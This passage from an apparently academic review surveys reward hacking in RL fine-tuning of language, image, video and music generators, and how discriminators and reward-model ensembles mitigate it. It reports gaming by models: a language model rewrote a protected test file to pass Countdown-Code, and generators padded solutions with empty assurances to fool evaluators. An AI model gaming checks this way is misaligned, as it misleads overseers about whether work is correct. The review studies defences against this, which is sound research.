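| Retrained, absolute target, shared start | 56.9 | 64.1 | 79.1 |
| Retrained, relative target | 69.4 | 65.9 | 80.8 |
| Retrained, relative target, kernel weight 0.05 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 81.0 |
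| Retrained, relative target, kernel weight 0.03 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 81.4 |

With the absolute target, retraining the reward model helped briefly, but the generator then began producing almost static videos, which were worse overall than those from the fixed-reward run at step 500. A higher learning rate led to the same collapse sooner. The reward model kept scoring both real and generated videos at about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target of 0.9 and training kept pushing it towards a higher score.

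The relative target kept motion near its original level, and the kernel anchor increased it. The benchmark's motion measure covers 72 videos, so the 12.5-point difference between the absolute and relative targets comes from nine videos. The kernel anchor also lowered image quality, and neither complete version scores higher overall than the pretrained generator. *CoRe*'s overall score in the paper's main ablation is 84.05, which matches neither complete run in the appendix.

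The experiments don't include a frozen reward model with the relative target and the kernel anchor, so it's unclear whether *CoRe* needs retraining to stay stable or whether the other two changes would be enough.

### Finding errors that an outside check can confirm

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compared a fixed model with one that keeps learning, but used a language model instead of a discriminator. This model reads the generator's output and proposes one likely error, such as a false claim in a biography or a test the program would fail. An external validator then checks the proposal. For biographies it consults Wikipedia, and for code it runs the test on both the generated program and a reference solution. If the error is real, the error finder gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

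The generator and discriminator both learn through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better output in a pair more likely relative to the worse one, measured against an anchor model. In the version with a fixed discriminator, only the generator learns.

For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B, the two versions were almost equally accurate. With the fixed error finder, 82.5% of the generator's claims were correct, compared with 81.7% when the error finder kept learning and 61.9% before training. But the generator made fewer claims with the fixed error finder, averaging 17.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect per biography, against 21.6 and 4.8 when the error finder kept learning. The untrained generator had made 19.6 correct claims, so part of the improvement with the fixed error finder came from leaving out claims. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on how much detail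 the biography was supposed to contain.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,000 coding problems. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the fixed error finder but stayed above 39% for the one that kept learning. Fewer bugs in the code could explain part of that fall. But the generator trained against the learning error finder scored slightly higher on the HumanEval benchmark (93.3% compared with 92.1%), so the larger share of successful tests probably doesn't mean that its code had more bugs. That difference in scores is only two of HumanEval's 164 problems, though.

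The validator limits how badly the fixed version can fail. A generator can avoid the errors that the error finder usually checks for, but it can't get a false claim marked error-free if the error finder flags that claim and the validator works. A frozen discriminator has no such check on its scores.

Two studies of reasoning also favour continued training. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), a jointly trained discriminator improved results more than a fixed one when used alongside a reward for correct answers. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Cooper* that updating a reward model for mathematical correctness reduced reward hacking. They paired answers from the current generator that a rule-based checker had accepted with versions that another model had deliberately made wrong. The reward model was therefore trained on the generator's current correct answers, but not directly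 on the generator's own mistakes.

### Distribution shift and the missing controls

These experiments give good evidence that fine-tuning moves a generator to outputs on which a frozen reward is no longer a useful guide. This is a form of distribution shift, where the data a model has to judge differ from the data it was trained on. In one of *CoRe*'s fixed-reward runs, the generated videos still scored highly even though they had become almost completely separate from real videos in the reward model's feature space, with only 1.3% of each video's nearest neighbours coming from the other group.

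It is less clear how much of the damage came from wrong scores and how much from weak KL penalties. Ye and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.001. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal score under GAD's loss is the log density ratio plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant has no effect on GRPO. In the formula for a frozen discriminator, a KL weight of 0.001 raises the density ratio to the power of 1,000. GRPO's normalisation changes the exponent, but a perfectly accurate frozen discriminator, unlike a co-trained one, would still push the generator far past the data. Neither chatbot study reports testing its frozen discriminator at several KL weights, so a frozen discriminator with a much heavier penalty remains a possible alternative to retraining.

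Training on old samples can also work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, collected the student's answers once, before any fine-tuning, and paired them with GPT-5-Chat's. After a short warm-up, they trained the student on these fixed pairs with DPO. This matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, and training was ten times faster. Wiliński and colleagues also tried DPO on saved answers after SFT. The resulting model won 82.0% of comparisons with the original model, close to the 85.8% for the refitted discriminator and far above the 58.1% for the frozen one. DPO doesn't reward the student for new answers that it samples during training, so the student has less opportunity to discover and reinforce an exploit. The danger seems to come from using a frozen score to reward new answers as the student keeps exploring.

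None of these comparisons used several discriminators at different scales, and the chatbot studies measured length and quality as rated by judges, but not variety. Ye and colleagues did run a small simulation where the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student could represent only one. The student trained by imitation spread its probability across all the peaks, while the GAD student concentrated on the peaks it could reach. Retraining the discriminator didn't make this limited student cover the full range of the data.

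## Can a discriminator protect a task reward in image and language models?

In most of those experiments, the discriminator's score was the generator's only reward. Developers can also add a discriminator to make an existing task reward harder to exploit, as Wu and colleagues did with GAPT. Similar methods have reduced reward hacking in language and image models, and to some extent in video, but some studies measured the benefit only with the rewards used in training.

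### How the two rewards check each other

Damani and colleagues ran the clearest test, using a puzzle called Countdown-Code that is easy to cheat at. A language model has to reach a target number by combining three or four others, for example 56 from 2, 29 and 54. It returns a solution file and a test file, and is told not to change the test file. The task reward is computed by running the returned test on the returned solution, so the model can get full marks by rewriting the test to accept any answer.

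A discriminator that compares the returned files with demonstrations can learn to recognise a rewritten test. Files that look like the demonstrations still fail the original test if the arithmetic is wrong. A trick that raises either the discriminator reward or the test reward therefore tends to lower the other.

A bad output can still score well on both the task reward and the discriminator if the reference data contains the same flaw, or if the flaw is in something the discriminator doesn't receive. In Countdown-Code, for instance, the discriminator receives the two files but not the model's reasoning.

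The demonstrations for Countdown-Code came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheat. Suppose that all of the generator's passing answers are cheats. An ideal discriminator scores a cheat at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, and scores the generator's first honest solutions at nearly 1. This gap shrinks as cheating becomes rarer, and once cheats make up 10% of the passing answers, both kinds of answer score 0.5. In theory, the generator should therefore end up cheating about as often as the demonstrations do.

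In practice, the generator, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated more than 96% of the time with only the task reward and 1% of the time with the discriminator. With the discriminator, it was also nearly as accurate on the original tests as a model trained directly on them. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. The final rate may be so low because half of the discriminator's generated examples come from a store of outputs from the whole of training, including old cheats. Reinforcement learning also can't bring back a trick that the generator no longer produces.

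Neither the discriminator nor imitation of the demonstrations improved accuracy much without the task reward. A KL penalty without the discriminator didn't prevent cheating, which stayed above 96% at every weight Damani and colleagues tried. But the largest weight was 0.01. At that weight, making a cheat a hundred times as likely reduces the reward by only about 0.05, while passing the test earns 1. A much heavier penalty might have worked, with some loss of accuracy.

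### Multiplying the rewards

The reward in this method is

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes}] \cdot g\big(D(\phi(y))\big)$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the part or description of the output that the discriminator receives, and $g$ converts its probability into a reward. Since failed answers earn nothing, Damani and colleagues train the discriminator only on generated answers that pass, so it can't succeed just by telling right answers from wrong ones.

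The choice of $g$ matters more here than when the discriminator is the only reward. The logit of an ideal discriminator has a negative average over the generator's own samples unless they match the demonstrations. If that average is −0.5, a generator that passes 80% of the time gets an average reward of −0.4, while one that passes 40% of the time gets −0.2, so failing more often raises the reward. Using the probability itself, $g(D) = D$, avoids this. It also keeps every reward between 0 and 1, which reduces the noise in the gradient.

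Adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for bug fixing, but much less well for Countdown-Code. When the discriminator confidently classifies a cheat as fake, multiplying pushes the cheat's reward towards zero, but adding still leaves it the full point for passing.

### Bug fixes and stories

For bug fixing, the training data consisted of 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with tests and a human fix. A generator trained only to pass the tests often rewrote the whole program. Adding the discriminator kept accuracy about the same, but the fixes changed much less of the original code. In one example, the faulty program stored the result of Python's `sort()` method, which returns nothing. The generator trained with the discriminator corrected only this and one wrong operator. The generator trained only to pass the tests wrote a new program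 that still failed.

In the third task, the generator wrote stories for prompts from Reddit, and another language model judged them to provide the task reward. The generator trained only on this reward won slightly more comparisons than the one that also had a discriminator, but its stories were less varied and less like the human ones. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

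This discriminator's input was a short description of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The length of the generated stories then swung up and down during training, and the task reward was lower.

### Retraining an image preference model

In the image experiments, Mao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and compared their method, Adv-GRPO, with Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to image generators with the same task rewards but without their additions. When the task reward was PickScore, they retrained PickScore itself as the discriminator by updating the last two layers of its image encoder. They did this only when generated images got a higher average score than the reference images, which they treated as a sign of reward hacking.

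The second task reward is the accuracy of text in the image, as read by optical character recognition (OCR). This reward follows fixed rules, so it can't be retrained as a discriminator. Instead, the generator gets

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{OCR}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x_{\text{generated}}, x_{\text{reference}})$$

where the second term is the similarity between the generated image and a reference image for the same prompt, measured with CLIP. Nothing in this reward learns during training, so it isn't adversarial. In a further version, the discriminator built on DINOv2, which scores whole images and patches, is the only reward.

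| Method | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SD3 before fine-tuning | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.60 | 0.68 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Adv-GRPO with that task reward | 22.78 | 0.91 |
| Adv-GRPO with DINOv2 only | 21.90 | 0.69 |

Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO score almost the same on both tasks, but human judges preferred the image quality of the PickScore version of Adv-GRPO to Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time. Two generators can therefore reach almost the same score on a flawed reward with noticeably different images, and PickScore can't show which of them exploited the reward more.

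For the text task, Adv-GRPO uses no discriminator, yet the judges preferred its images on aesthetics by a larger margin, 85.3% of the time. A fixed similarity may be enough here because it is highest when the generated image matches the reference in CLIP's features. A frozen discriminator can give its highest scores to images that have moved well past the references.

These additions reduced the damage in both versions but did not remove it. The judges preferred the PickScore version to the original SD3 on aesthetics 72.6% of the time but found its image quality worse. The text version followed prompts better than SD3, with a 77.6% win rate, but did slightly worse on aesthetics.

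The DINOv2 version improved on SD3 in aesthetics, quality and fit to the prompt, with a 72.4% win rate on aesthetics. It gained much less on PickScore and text accuracy than the versions trained for those scores. The judges also preferred it to Flow-GRPO trained on a fixed DINO similarity to the references, 66.3% of the time for quality and 75.2% for aesthetics. This suggests that a discriminator that keeps learning can work better than a fixed similarity reward, although this discriminator also scores patches, which may have contributed to the result.

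With the KL penalty, PickScore rose only about an eighth as much as with Adv-GRPO, and text accuracy rose two thirds as much. Mao and colleagues report results for only one penalty weight, so it isn't clear whether another would have struck a better balance.

It is also unclear how well the retrained rewards kept up with the generator. Mao and colleagues state in their supplement that generated images scored higher than the references throughout training. If those scores came from the retrained PickScore, the condition for retraining was always met, and retraining never brought the generated images' average score below the references'.

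### The choice of reference data

Qwen-Image generated the reference images for Adv-GRPO, so the discriminator pulls SD3 towards Qwen-Image's output rather than towards photographs. This makes the method a kind of distillation. Judges preferred the results to SD3's, but this may partly reflect a preference for Qwen-Image's style. If Qwen-Image often makes a certain mistake, the discriminator is not trained to penalise it.

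Mao and colleagues use this dependence to change a generator's style. When they replaced the references with anime or science fiction pictures, fine-tuning moved SD3 towards those styles. Using only 200 references raised the DINO similarity to them from 0.592 to 0.621, as much as using the full set did.

Other methods choose different targets. *RealGen* (2025) rewards images that detectors of AI-generated pictures fail to flag, so the generator's target depends on what those detectors learned about photographs. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares each image with the frozen starting model's image for the same prompt. Its reward depends on whether a known fault, such as a drift in style, has become stronger. Faults visible in a single image, such as garbled text that nobody requested, don't need this comparison. Using the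 starting model as the reference can stop a generator from getting worse in these ways, but any improvement has to come from the task reward.

### Images in a few steps

Most image generators need dozens of denoising steps to make a picture. *AdvDMD* trains them to need only two or four, by combining distillation from the original generator with GRPO. The reward comes from a discriminator, trained alongside the generator, that scores the noisy images at every step as well as the final one. The discriminator's reference images come from the Adv-GRPO dataset, so they were probably also made by Qwen-Image.

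The paper contrasts this with fixed rewards. Flow-GRPO trained a four-step version of SD3.5 on HPS, another model of human preference, and raised its HPS score to 0.324, compared with 0.282 for the original 40-step generator. But DeQA, a separate measure of image quality, was lower (3.91 compared with 4.14), and the images had blurred areas and distorted colours. With PickScore as the reward, DeQA was lower still, at 3.84, and PickScore itself was almost the same as the original's (0.224 and 0.223).

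This doesn't show that the adversarial reward prevents the damage. The runs with fixed rewards used no distillation, and without it a generator cut from 40 steps to four will probably produce blurry images whatever its reward. In the PickScore run, the reward was hardly higher than the original generator's, so there is little sign that exploiting it caused the blur. A fairer test would use the same distillation for both generators and change only the reward.

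A better comparison is with DMD2, a distillation method that trains a discriminator but passes its gradient directly to the generator. On DPG-Bench, which mainly tests whether images match detailed prompts, DMD2 scored 82.38 with four steps and *AdvDMD* scored 84.65, just above the original 40-step generator's 84.55. On GenEval, which tests object counts, colours and positions, DMD2 scored 0.66, *AdvDMD* 0.70 and the original generator 0.69.

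The 84.65 appears to come from a version that also used HPS and ClipScore, a measure of how well an image fits its prompt, as rewards. With the discriminator alone, the score was 84.06, so adding the two fixed rewards didn't harm the match to the prompt, which is mildly encouraging. But the paper reports no DeQA scores for any version with the discriminator, and its only evidence that the discriminator prevented blur is sample images.

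### Movement in video

Fine-tuning on real videos can make a video generator's output almost static. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with two discriminators trained to tell real motion from generated motion. One judges neighbouring frames, using a map of the brightness changes that the estimated motion doesn't explain. The other follows randomly chosen points through the whole clip. There is no separate task reward. The discriminators reward good motion, so the generator could raise its score at the expense of the rest of the picture.

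The loss combines ordinary training on real videos with a term that makes the generator's higher-scoring videos more likely. The ablation on Stable Video Diffusion compares frozen and retrained discriminators, with the rest of the method unchanged. In the table, appearance and motion are averages from VBench, and the motion score measures the amount of movement. FVD measures distance from real videos, so lower is better.

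| Discriminators | Appearance | Motion | Motion score | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 83.68 | 85.89 | 4.39 | 395.87 |
| Neighbouring frames, frozen | 82.53 | 87.18 | 3.75 | 472.20 |
| Neighbouring frames, retrained | 83.06 | 87.28 | 3.75 | 451.20 |
| Both, frozen | 82.48 | 89.31 | 4.14 | 460.00 |
| Both, retrained | 83.63 | 86.98 | 4.35 | 401.76 |

Retraining improved appearance and FVD in both comparisons, even though neither discriminator receives the picture itself. Distorted objects may produce unusual motion, which a retrained discriminator can learn to recognise. But retraining both discriminators lowered the motion average from 89.31 to 86.98, and the resulting generator was close to the original on every measure, so part of the protection may have come from changing the generator less.

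These experiments also give some evidence for using discriminators at two time scales. Adding a long-range discriminator, which covers the whole clip, raised the motion average by 2.13 points when the discriminators were frozen, without much change in appearance. When they were retrained, it raised the motion score from 3.75 to 4.35 and improved FVD. Ye, Yang and colleagues argue that a generator can score well on the short-range discriminator with flickering textures, but needs actual movement to score well on the long-range one. They didn't test a second short-range discriminator, so some of the benefit could come from having two discriminators, whatever their time scales.

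### Measuring the protection independently

A generator trained against a discriminator will usually score well on it, so a fair test needs a measure that does not depend on the discriminator.

| Experiment | Discriminator's input | Separate check | Result of that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, puzzles | Solution and test files | Original tests | Cheating almost disappeared |
| Damani and colleagues, stories | Descriptions of the stories | A second language-model judge | Win rate stayed nearly as high |
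| Mao and colleagues, PickScore | Whole images | Human judges | Better than Flow-GRPO, but lower quality than SD3 |
| *AdvDMD* | Noisy and finished images | Prompt-matching benchmarks | Better than DMD2, but blur not measured |
| Ye, Yang and colleagues | Motion features | Appearance and FVD | Less damage, but also a smaller change |

The puzzle result is the most convincing because the original tests are objective and were not used in training. It is also an easy case, because the discriminator sees the whole rewritten test file. For the stories, GPT-5.5 judged the final results, while a Gemini model supplied the task reward. The measure of variety is less independent because it counts features, such as tone and plot structure, that also appear in the descriptions given to the discriminator.

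Human judges are a strong check on Adv-GRPO, but the number of judgements is uncertain. The main paper reports 12,000 across ten comparisons, while the supplement by Mao and colleagues describes 300, with three annotators for each of 100 questions. The margin of error on the 70% would be about five percentage points if there were 300 judgements for each comparison, but about sixteen if there were 300 in total.

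A frozen detector can also pass an independent test. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets, under every task reward they tried. They used about 200 generated images, some with such faults and some without, to optimise the prompt for asking a vision-language model whether an image contains artefacts. The probability that the model answers "no" becomes an extra reward. This detector serves the same purpose as a discriminator between real and generated data, although it separates generated images with faults from generated images without them.

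Hong, Kao and colleagues evaluated the results with GPT-4o, which had no part in the reward. Training the 7-billion-parameter image generator Janus-Pro on HPS alone lowered its realism score from 0.547 to 0.475 and raised its aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653. Adding the artefact detector raised realism to 0.661, while the aesthetic score was 0.582, still above the original. Realism also improved with every other task reward they tested. They didn't compare this detector with a retrained one, and retraining might have improved the results further. But over roughly 3,000 steps, a fixed detector aimed at a known fault was enough to improve realism as judged by GPT-4o.

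## Does adding more reward models make the reward harder to exploit?

The artefact detector worked because Hong, Kao and colleagues knew which fault to look for. When developers don't know where a reward will fail, they can combine several reward models and hope that each fails in a different place. In experiments with language models, combining reward models usually delays over-optimisation and sometimes prevents it, but it does little about errors that all the models share.

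### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose each of four reward models wrongly gives a high score to 1% of bad samples. If their errors are independent, all four give a high score to only one bad sample in 100 million. How much this helps depends on the rule that combines the four scores into one reward. The simplest rule takes the mean. A more conservative rule takes the minimum, so a sample needs a high score from every model to get a high reward. A third subtracts a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from the mean, which lowers the reward when the scores differ.

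The table applies these rules to three samples. The scores are unbounded, like logits, and the last column subtracts one standard deviation.

| Sample | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Bad, fools one model | 6.0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.13 | −0.50 | −1.69 |
| Bad, fools all four | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.86 |

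The mean ranks the sample that fools one model above the good sample, because one very high score outweighs three low ones. The other two rules rank it below the good sample. But all three rules give their highest reward to the sample that fools all four models. The spread of the scores doesn't help in that case, because the models agree.

The mean is safer when scores can't be extreme. If they are probabilities, a sample with scores of 0.99, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 averages 0.32, well below a good sample that gets 0.7 from every model. The cautious rules also penalise a good sample when a single model wrongly gives it a low score. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and −1 have a mean of 1.25 but a minimum of −1.

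### When the errors are correlated

Models trained in similar ways tend to make similar mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for what averaging achieves in that case. If $J$ models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

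Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. At a correlation of 0.5, ten models reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent models would, and no number of models can reduce it more than two independent ones would.

Optimisation then favours the samples where the remaining error is largest. Afrin and Shihab show that when a generator draws $K$ samples and keeps the one with the highest score, the ensemble overrates that sample by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the models' mean error. The bound holds if the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the generator draws 1,000 samples, the bound is 3.7 for one model, 1.9 for four models with independent errors and 2.9 for four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

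Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as accurate models would give if long answers really were one point better. Only outside information, such as an outside judge's scores, can separate these cases. But when a researcher measures each model's error against a single judge, the judge's own mistakes look like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest using two judges whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a separate model.

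Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for fine-tuning with a KL penalty. If a developer rewards the generator with the mean of $n$ reward models from the same training procedure, then as $n$ grows, the generator's true quality approaches that of a generator trained on the procedure's average reward. If this average is correct, the gap to the ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many models. If the average is biased, adding models only brings the generator closer to the one that optimises the biased reward.

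Even the favourable half of this result guarantees little when the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is small, because its bound contains a constant that can be as large as $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.04$, the constant can reach $25e^{50}$.

### Experiments with preference models

Most of the controlled evidence comes from preference models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of an answer. They used this "gold" model's labels on pairs of answers to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and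 keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, two simple curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. The formulas peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ falls back to the starting model's quality at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the over-optimisation. *Scaling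 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used much the same setup to test whether an ensemble could prevent the fall. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, built on the same pretrained model and trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They compared the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance as rewards.

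For best-of-$n$ with correct labels, all three rules ended about 30% above the average single model, with no over-optimisation. With noisy labels the gain was about 75%, but the mean over-optimised. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which clearly lowered the final gold score. Four or five models were enough to get most of the benefit.

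Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the generator trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently moved the generator towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

The results were less favourable with human labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model for each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but often disagreed on answers selected by optimisation, especially if their pretraining differed. Two models with different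 pretraining chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, while models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers.

Summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ with an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models beat the starting model's summaries in 90% of comparisons, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same data. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles of five models that shared their pretraining and averaged 85.3% for single models. With reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell as training continued, most often for single models and least often for separately pretrained ensembles. Evaluation with a second judge, which had not been trained on the preference data, showed more reward hacking.

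The choice of rule mattered less than it did for Coste and colleagues. The mean usually did about as well as any other rule, although the cautious rules did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were smaller. This makes sense if caution mainly guards against random differences between models, which are larger when the models are small or the labels noisy.

No ensemble prevented the hacks that every member rewarded. In the chatbot's training data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After fine-tuning against the ensemble, or against any of three of its five members, roughly half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was trained for factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement between reward models is a good guide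 to errors near the boundary between good and bad examples, but that far from the training data all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Part of the difference may come from how the two studies defined quality. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and to judge the results, so any flaw the proxies learned from it would have counted as quality.

### Do different model families help?

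Models pretrained separately on the same kind of data may still be too similar. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in reward models to the language models they are built on. An obvious next step is to combine models from different developers.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a generator on school-level mathematics problems. The reward was the log-probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a solution is correct. When the generator judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

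Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the generator itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but the generator learned to produce phrasing that most of the evaluators scored highly, and the same collapse followed. Averaging log-probabilities is already fairly cautious, since one evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001 contributes −6.9 to the sum.

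A small amount of outside information worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the true answers for 10% of the training prompts, and declined slightly when it had only 1%.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains the generator against the whole set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, rather than against a handful of trained models. The protection then doesn't depend on which models a developer trained, but someone still has to judge how strong the correlation is.

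### Combining different image rewards

Image researchers often combine rewards that measure different qualities. Hong, Kao and colleagues tested this with HPS, a human-preference model, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. Training on HPS alone produced oversaturated images that matched their prompts less well. Training on Grounding DINO alone produced simple scenes with lower aesthetic scores. Training on both gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the images still had oversaturated colours and distorted objects.

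To find out why the distortions survived, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had artefacts and one that didn't. Eight existing rewards scored the clean image higher between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half. HPS managed 53%, close to chance, and Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs. Adding two rewards that barely respond to artefacts does little to discourage them. Two of the eight scored the flawed image higher about 60% of the time, so including them could make the problem worse.

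The artefact detector, which Hong, Kao and colleagues call ArtifactReward, chose correctly 80% of the time. That figure may overstate its accuracy if the pairs overlap with the images used to tune its prompt, but the fine-tuning results don't depend on it. The table shows GPT-4o's realism scores for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, which started at 0.547.

| Rewards used in fine-tuning | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward added |
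|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM (a language model that checks fit to the prompt) | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| All three and a question-answering model | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Combining four rewards without ArtifactReward improved realism, but combining HPS with ArtifactReward produced more realistic images. The four rewards scored higher on consistency with the prompt (0.466 compared with 0.426), which ArtifactReward isn't designed to measure.

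Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) describe a similar limit in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, where the critic is a value model. When they trained an image generator only on GenEval, the test of object counts, colours and positions, it drew the right objects but simplified or dropped the background. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes. They report that this made reward hacking milder and delayed it, but that the generator could still end up relying on shortcuts in long runs, so they recommend stopping early.

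Slower optimisation may explain part of such a delay. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.976 on GenEval when Liang and colleagues trained it on GenEval alone, and 0.924 when they trained it for the same number of steps on GenEval, HPS and a CLIP score together. The model trained on all three rewards also had a lower HPS score than the one trained on HPS alone. A fair test would compare images from single-reward and combined-reward models at equal GenEval scores.

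### From preference models to discriminators at several scales

Gao and colleagues describe both discriminators and reward models as fixed learned proxies that a generator can over-optimise. The findings about shared errors probably apply to frozen discriminators too, because a frozen discriminator also learns from limited data and then has to score unfamiliar samples. Discriminators built on the same pretrained model are likely to overrate the same samples.

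But an ensemble can't prevent over-optimisation of a frozen discriminator. Maximising even a perfect one makes the generator overshoot the data distribution, whereas maximising a perfect preference model would at least produce good answers. In the toy example with three song endings, perfect discriminators all give the same scores, so the three rules leave those scores unchanged. A generator with a light KL penalty would still end almost every song with C.

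There is much less evidence about co-trained discriminators. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles help when the reward models are retrained, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues found no benefit in their text experiments. Some co-trained discriminators would also need adjusting before taking the minimum score across an ensemble. The Bradley–Terry loss used in GAD depends only on differences between scores, so each model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this in their reward models by adding a small penalty that keeps the scores of each pair centred near zero.

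Varying the window length should produce more varied errors than varying the random seed, because short and long windows detect different faults. But in ReaLchords, Wu and colleagues trained the models at every scale on the same songs with the same kind of mismatched pairs. Within each type of model, they changed only the input length, not the architecture or training settings. None of the models learned what a strange chord track looks like, so they can all miss that fault.

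Adding more models of the same kind can help a little. In ReaLchords, pairing two discriminative models trained with different seeds raised harmony from 44.3% to 46.2%, as much as pairing one with a contrastive model. However, adding the two scores together also doubled the weight of the reward. For variety, new information seems to matter more. GAPT's eight frozen models all scored how well the chords fit the melody, and most of the lost variety returned only with the discriminator trained on the generator's own chords.

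Scores from models at different scales should also be combined differently from scores from models trained with different seeds. If two copies of the same model disagree, at least one is wrong, so it makes sense to lower the reward. But a model scoring a short window and one scoring the whole song can disagree and both be right, because a good song can contain one bad bar. Taking the minimum over all windows would base the reward on that bar alone, which is the harshness that Wu and colleagues introduced short windows to avoid. It would be more sensible to combine the copies at each scale cautiously and then average across scales, with weights that account for double counting. None of these studies tested that combination, and it would multiply the number of models needed to score each sample.

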